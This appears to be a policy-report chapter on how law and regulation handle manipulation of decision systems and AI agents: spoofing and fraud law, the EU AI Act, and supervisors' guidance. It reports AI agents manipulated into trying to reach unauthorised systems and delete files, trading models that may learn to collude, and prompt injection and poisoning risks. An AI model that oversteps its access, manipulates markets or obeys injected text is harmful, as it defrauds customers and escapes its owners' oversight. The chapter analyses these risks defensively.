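Legislators wrote most of the laws that apply to these attacks with human traders and clerks and ordinary break-ins in mind. Separate rules cover the firms and public bodies that run decision systems. An attacker can therefore fool a bank's model without clearly committing a crime, even if the bank has followed every rule that applies to it.

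### Laws that bind attackers

| Law | What the authorities have to show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing in futures markets | The trader meant to cancel an order when placing it | Completed trades made to mislead others |
| EU ban on market manipulation | A trade, order or report gave a false signal or produced an artificial price | Markets that the ban does not cover |
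| US wire fraud | Someone used a false statement that mattered in order to get money or property | Exploits that need no lie |
| Computer-misuse laws | Someone entered or altered a computer without permission | False information sent through a channel open to everyone |

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, is the broadest of these for finance. It covers misleading trades and orders, and false reports by someone who knew or should have known they were false. Regulators don't have to show that anybody believed the signal, so the rules apply whether the victim was a person or a program. But broad wording doesn't guarantee a conviction. The Norwegian court acquitted Veiby and Larsen even though their conduct fitted the wording of a similar ban.

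Computer-misuse laws clearly cover break-ins, such as the Binance theft, but are poorly suited to attacks through inputs that anyone may use. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court decided that people who misuse information they are allowed to look up do not "exceed authorized access" under the main federal hacking law. They do so only by entering files or areas that are closed to them, which posting a false report does not involve.

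Prompt injection is harder to classify because an AI assistant is supposed to read emails from strangers, but its owner never agreed to let them give it orders. British law also bans unauthorised acts meant to make a computer's data less reliable, which might cover poisoning a lender's records. But a person who publishes misleading text on their own website could argue that they needed nobody's permission.

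### Whether a machine can be deceived

Fraud traditionally requires a person who believes a lie. In 1986 West Germany created the crime of computer fraud because its ordinary fraud law applied only when a human was deceived. The new crime included causing a loss by feeding false data into a computer or by interfering with its processing without authority. Britain changed the definition of fraud instead. Under its Fraud Act 2006, a false statement submitted to a machine designed to receive it can count as fraud, even if no human reads it.

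The US wire fraud law has no such clause. The Peraire-Bueno case did not settle the matter, because the false data in the brothers' signature did not affect what the software did. A court might decide differently if a lie had caused a program to pay.

Even the British clause would not help much against an attacker who tells no lies. The German crime is broader, but its scope depends on what counts as "unauthorised". For one form of the offence, German courts have asked whether the same act would have deceived a human in the computer's place. That test works for a stolen bank card but much less well for a malformed signature, which has no obvious human equivalent.

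Laws that require intent are also harder to apply when a program does the manipulating. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that trading models might learn to collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending or knowing it. The US spoofing ban requires intent, and so do the criminal offences that EU law obliges member states to create. The EU's civil ban on misleading trades does not mention intent, so a regulator could still fine the firm. But the programs in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulation would be a hard case even under that ban, because they made only real trades and never communicated.

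### Duties of firms that run decision systems

Since 2018, EU firms that trade by algorithm have had to test their programs, limit the price, size and number of their orders, and be able to cancel all of them at once. US brokers have to apply financial limits to customers' orders, including those from a private customer's AI agent, before the orders reach the market. These rules are mainly meant to stop a faulty program from harming the market. They also limit how much an attacker can make a program trade, but they don't specifically require firms to test how their programs react to false news.

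Rules on model risk require banks to check whether their models are reliable. In 2011, US regulators issued influential guidance calling for people independent of a model's developers to challenge its assumptions. Since May 2024, the Bank of England has applied similar principles to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. An independent reviewer who tests a credit model only on past borrowers could still miss manipulation, because those borrowers had not yet adapted to the model. Hennessy and Goodhart's method of simulating people's responses would be a better test, and reviewers may ask for it.

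Article 15 of the EU's AI Act directly addresses attacks on models, requiring high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The high-risk list includes scoring people's credit, pricing life and health insurance, deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and AI intended to influence how people vote. It does not include trading programs, and it exempts software that detects financial fraud.

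These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

When they do apply, courts may have to decide who counts as an unauthorised third party, since a loan applicant who exaggerates their income is entitled to fill in the form, and the Colombian officials who entered false answers were entitled to use the software. Article 15 also sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so its effect will depend heavily on the technical standards that accompany it.

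### Consultations, benefits and public contracts

US agencies have to consider relevant comments on a proposed rule, but they don't have to count them as votes. An agency could legally answer the argument in eight million identical letters just once. Companies still pay for large numbers of comments because the numbers matter politically. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, recommended letting people whose names were misused have the comment removed or made anonymous. This helps those people, but it comes too late to change the impression that the total made on officials.

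EU data-protection law lets people ask for a human to review important decisions made entirely by a machine, with some exceptions. A White House memo of April 2025 required US federal agencies to test and monitor the AI they use for high-impact decisions, keep it under human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Appeals mainly catch errors that harm the person affected. They would have caught little of the manipulation in Colombia, because a family that wrongly receives a benefit has no reason to complain.

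EU public buyers must publish the criteria they will use to choose a winning bid, and usually the weight of each. This makes favouritism harder, but bidders can also use the criteria to game the scoring. Scoring bids is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. The Act would not bind Albania's government anyway, because Albania is not an EU member.

Trending lists fall under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. It requires the largest platforms to assess how people could manipulate their services, including with fake accounts, and to take reasonable measures in response. It does not limit how many trends may be fake.

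### What supervisors have said about AI agents

In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that attackers might poison a firm's training data or use prompt injection to extract confidential information. It also warned that trading models might exploit weaknesses in rivals' strategies, or learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that cause it. The Bank thought that existing rules on market conduct and on senior managers' personal responsibility already addressed some of these risks, and it planned to monitor the rest.

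A year later, the Bank of England was more worried. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) states that AI risks are likely to increase, potentially rapidly, and calls for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was waiting to see what happened, pointing to its tests of whether AI agents would herd, all trading the same way at once.

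In June the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability went further, saying in *Agents of change* that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was unrealistic to expect a human to check everything an agent does (Breeden, 2026). She asked whether markets need a switch that stops trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a crash, and who should be liable when an agent makes a mistaken or fraudulent payment. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, calls this a potential shift after years of insistence that existing frameworks were sufficient.

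The most detailed advice on manipulation comes from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities but cannot bind them. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists poisoning, prompt injection, evasion, and planting false data in an agent's memory. For agents that handle money, it suggests requiring human approval above a set value, recording every transaction, and restricting direct access to payment systems. It also suggests checking whether human reviewers are approving everything.

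The board published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the board now wants firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a human. It also dropped its June suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes that all twelve practices are voluntary.

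The final guidance includes one test. DIGIT reports that a large life insurer found its agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they were not allowed to use, and that one tried to delete data files. Without a count of attempts, this is evidence of biasing at most.

The draft defines evasion as small, hard-to-detect changes to an input. This definition covers lookalike letters in a headline but not a completely false headline, which was the more effective attack on Wang and Saxena's agent. The draft's advice on accurate data and comparing sources would help more with false headlines than its advice on cyberattacks would.

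Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton University, thinks people still underestimate the danger. In an interview summarised in TicinoNews' *«L'IA potrebbe manipolare (anche) i mercati finanziari»* (2026), he imagines several AI agents buying one company's shares while optimism about it spreads on social media. The agents then sell to ordinary investors at the inflated price. He thinks they could do this hundreds of times a day, in bond and currency markets as well as stock markets.

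Brunnermeier's warning is a forecast, and he accepts that people still make most trading decisions at investment funds. His main example of agents coordinating is an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Investigators could read those messages, but speculators that coordinate only through prices, like the ones in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulation, would leave none. That makes the simulation more worrying for market regulators than the Hugging Face attack. Repeating the scheme hundreds of times a day would be difficult, however, because the agents would need new buyers each time and would give investigators a pattern to search for.

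### Changing the attacker's calculation

Suppose an attack costs $20,000, works 30% of the time and brings in $200,000 when it does. The attacker also has a 2% chance of paying a $500,000 penalty. The expected profit is $60,000 − $20,000 − $10,000, or $30,000. Policy can remove that profit in four ways.

| What policy changes | Now | Level at which the attacker only breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $20,000 | $50,000 |
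| Gain from a success | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of success | 30% | 15% |
| Chance of the penalty | 2% | 8% |

A foreign government cares less about money and penalties, so policy is likely to have much effect on it only by making manipulation harder or less likely to succeed.

**Verified identity** makes it more expensive to pretend to be many people. If a confirmation step had raised the price of the broadband industry's fake comments from 49 cents to $5 each, the same budget would have bought 840,000 instead of 8.5 million. But confirmation also puts off honest people, especially those who lack documents or have reason to fear retaliation. It would not have stopped the sellers of Turkish trends from using real people's accounts, and fraudsters already attack identity checks directly. An agency could instead contact a random sample of the people named on comments, which costs less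 and burdens fewer people.

**Authenticated data** carries a digital signature that proves who sent it. This would make it harder to alter prices on their way from a broker, but it doesn't prove that a statement is true. The false report in 2013, for example, came from the Associated Press's real account. Waiting for a second source would have helped then, but less so during the tariff rumour of 2025, when Reuters repeated the claim and credited CNBC. The two sources have to be independent, and waiting for both slows a firm down. Simple filters for altered text, like the one Rizvani and colleagues wrote, are a better trade-off.

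**Limits and delays** reduce what a successful attacker can take. Regulators already cap the size of some commodity positions, and a lender could cap how much anyone borrows against a thinly traded asset. A borrowing cap works only if the lender can tell when two accounts belong to the same person, as Eisenberg's did.

Mango could also have valued collateral at its average price over the past 24 hours. Even if the price had jumped thirteenfold at once and stayed there for half an hour, the average would have risen by only 25%:

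(23.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 13) / 24 = 1.25

The disadvantage of using an average is that it lags in a real crash. An hour after a price fell by half, the average would still be about 98% of the old price, so people could borrow against value that no longer existed. Delaying large withdrawals mostly causes inconvenience, and a wait of several hours would have given Binance's staff a chance to notice the theft.

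**Diverse models** make it harder to use one attack on many firms. The Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board worry that firms with the same models or data will act alike, though mainly because this could make a market crash worse. Using different models may not be enough, as Nehemya and colleagues' attack on three networks showed. Firms would also need to use different data and prepare it differently, which is expensive for small firms. A regulator would struggle to require this without choosing firms' suppliers for them.

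**Caps on inputs**, like the cap of 20 in the averaging example, make attacks less reliable with little downside, but they work badly when extreme values are real. A program that ignores every price change above 10% is safe from some false data but will miss the start of a crash.

**Human review** is the remedy supervisors recommend most, but the evidence for it is weak. Checking the 10,000 transactions that David Yakira's bots proposed each day would take 83 hours at 30 seconds each. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the board's advice as shaped by what human review can achieve at scale. The board's draft suggests using software to monitor agents and alert people when needed. That saves labour, but software that processes the same false report as the agent may also treat it as true.

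Attackers can also avoid an approval threshold by splitting up a payment. If a payment agent needs approval for anything over $10,000, an attacker can ask for eleven payments of $9,000, so the firm also needs to limit the agent's daily total.

**Random audits** work best against organised manipulation. Suppose an agency visits 1% of benefit claimants at home, chosen by lottery. A family that lied has a 1% chance of a visit, but an official who falsified 100 files has a 63% chance that at least one is checked, and with 1,000 files this is almost certain. The visitors must not work for the officials they are checking. Visits also cost money, and a 1% sample of Colombia's 18 million records would have meant 180,000 checks. Choosing by lottery makes visits hard to predict, which matters because fish vendors in Chile learned to evade predictable inspections.

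**Incident reporting** could raise the chance of a penalty by revealing attacks that repeat across firms. The Bank of England lists reports of AI-related incidents as a possible future source of information. EU financial firms have had to report major computer incidents since January 2025, but those rules might not cover a false headline that misled a bank's model while its computers worked normally. Firms may fear that a report will embarrass them or teach other attackers, so regulators would have to keep the details confidential. Reporting would also provide a count of attempts, which research lacks, though it would leave out those that nobody noticed.

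**Clearer liability** would establish who pays when an attack succeeds. Making companies responsible for checking the comments they buy would give them a reason to do so, which the net neutrality settlements did not. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse, up to £85,000, most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer. A similar rule for payments made by AI agents would encourage firms to build better safeguards, but customers might take less care, and firms might block more legitimate payments.

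### Keeping decision rules secret

The Kenyan experiment gives some support for keeping decision rules secret, although publishing the robust rule did much less harm than publishing the standard one. A lender that keeps its rule secret also doesn't need to measure how hard each feature is to change.

However, people have a strong claim to know why a rule went against them. US lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons. In February 2025 the EU's top court ruled that people facing automated credit decisions are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles applied to their data, but it did not require companies to hand over the algorithm. Even so, an applicant who learns that a high balance on one card counted against them also learns something about how to improve or game the score.

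Secrecy protects least against insiders, such as the Colombian administrators who knew the poverty formula. It can also make their manipulation harder to detect. Camacho and Conover could uncover it only because they had the formula and the individual records.

Outsiders sometimes have to attack a model to find out whether it treats people fairly. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that defences against attacks can therefore do harm. A defence that stops attacks by criminals will also stop the same attacks by researchers. If a lender keeps its model secret, extracting information from the model may be one of the only ways to discover whether it uses race or gender. Other attacks can reveal whether a company used someone's photograph to train a face-recognition system, which that person might need to know before going to court.

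The main example is the use of face recognition against peaceful protesters. The protesters wear masks, so the government improves its software to recognise covered faces. The protesters then try clothing and glasses designed to fool the software, and the government responds by scanning irises or analysing how people walk. Each government response improves the system's security and puts the protesters under closer surveillance. The software cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so calling both "attackers" hides a political choice about whom the system should serve.

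Albert and colleagues want companies to refuse to strengthen systems for governments that abuse human rights, and to build systems that record how customers use them. They admit that voluntary promises have not worked well against spyware makers. Recording attacks could also backfire, because a log of attempts to evade face recognition would help an abusive government find the people who tried.

The argument is strongest where people can't refuse or vote out a system, and much weaker for a trading program, because a spoofer is not resisting oppression. Lending falls in between, since a researcher looking for discrimination and a fraudster with 30 SIM cards might use the same weakness. Regulators could give approved researchers access to the full model and its records, tell applicants the reasons for decisions, and keep the exact weights private. Researchers would then have less need to attack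 the model. But this depends on an honest regulator, which the governments that most worry Albert and colleagues would not provide.

### New rules or better use of old ones

Hardly any of the documented cases needed a law about AI. Coscia went to prison under a ban on spoofing that also applies to human traders, and the marketing companies in the net neutrality case paid penalties for inventing comments. Rules written for one technology can also go out of date quickly. The Financial Stability Board removed its advice about "synthetic employees" after four months. If the advice had been binding, firms might already have spent money complying with it.

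Existing laws have failed in some of the largest cases. The Peraire-Bueno brothers were not convicted of fraud, partly because no rule of a regulated market forbade what they did. That gap has more to do with cryptocurrency than with AI. The EU has banned manipulation of crypto markets since December 2024, in wording similar to its ban for shares. Such a ban would not require proof that the brothers had lied to anyone, though a court would still have to decide whether their baited purchase gave a misleading signal.

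Old rules don't settle whether a customer has authorised a payment that someone tricked their AI agent into making. And laws that require intent may not cover a firm whose program learned to manipulate by itself. Breeden raises the first problem and suggests that agents may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. Narrow changes could deal with both problems. For example, the law could make a firm liable for its program's manipulation if the firm hadn't tested for it, even if no one intended it.

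The two sides also disagree about timing. Regulators who wait will know more about how firms use agents, but Manheim urged early action on such failures in 2018, before these systems spread. Waiting does more harm when the evidence disappears. Investigators cannot apply any law, old or new, to an agent's trade if nobody recorded what the agent read before making it. The Financial Stability Board's draft already recommends that firms record the data and tools an agent used and its reasoning at each decision. Making such records compulsory would require firms to store more data and give up some privacy, but it would not require regulators to predict how the next attack will work.
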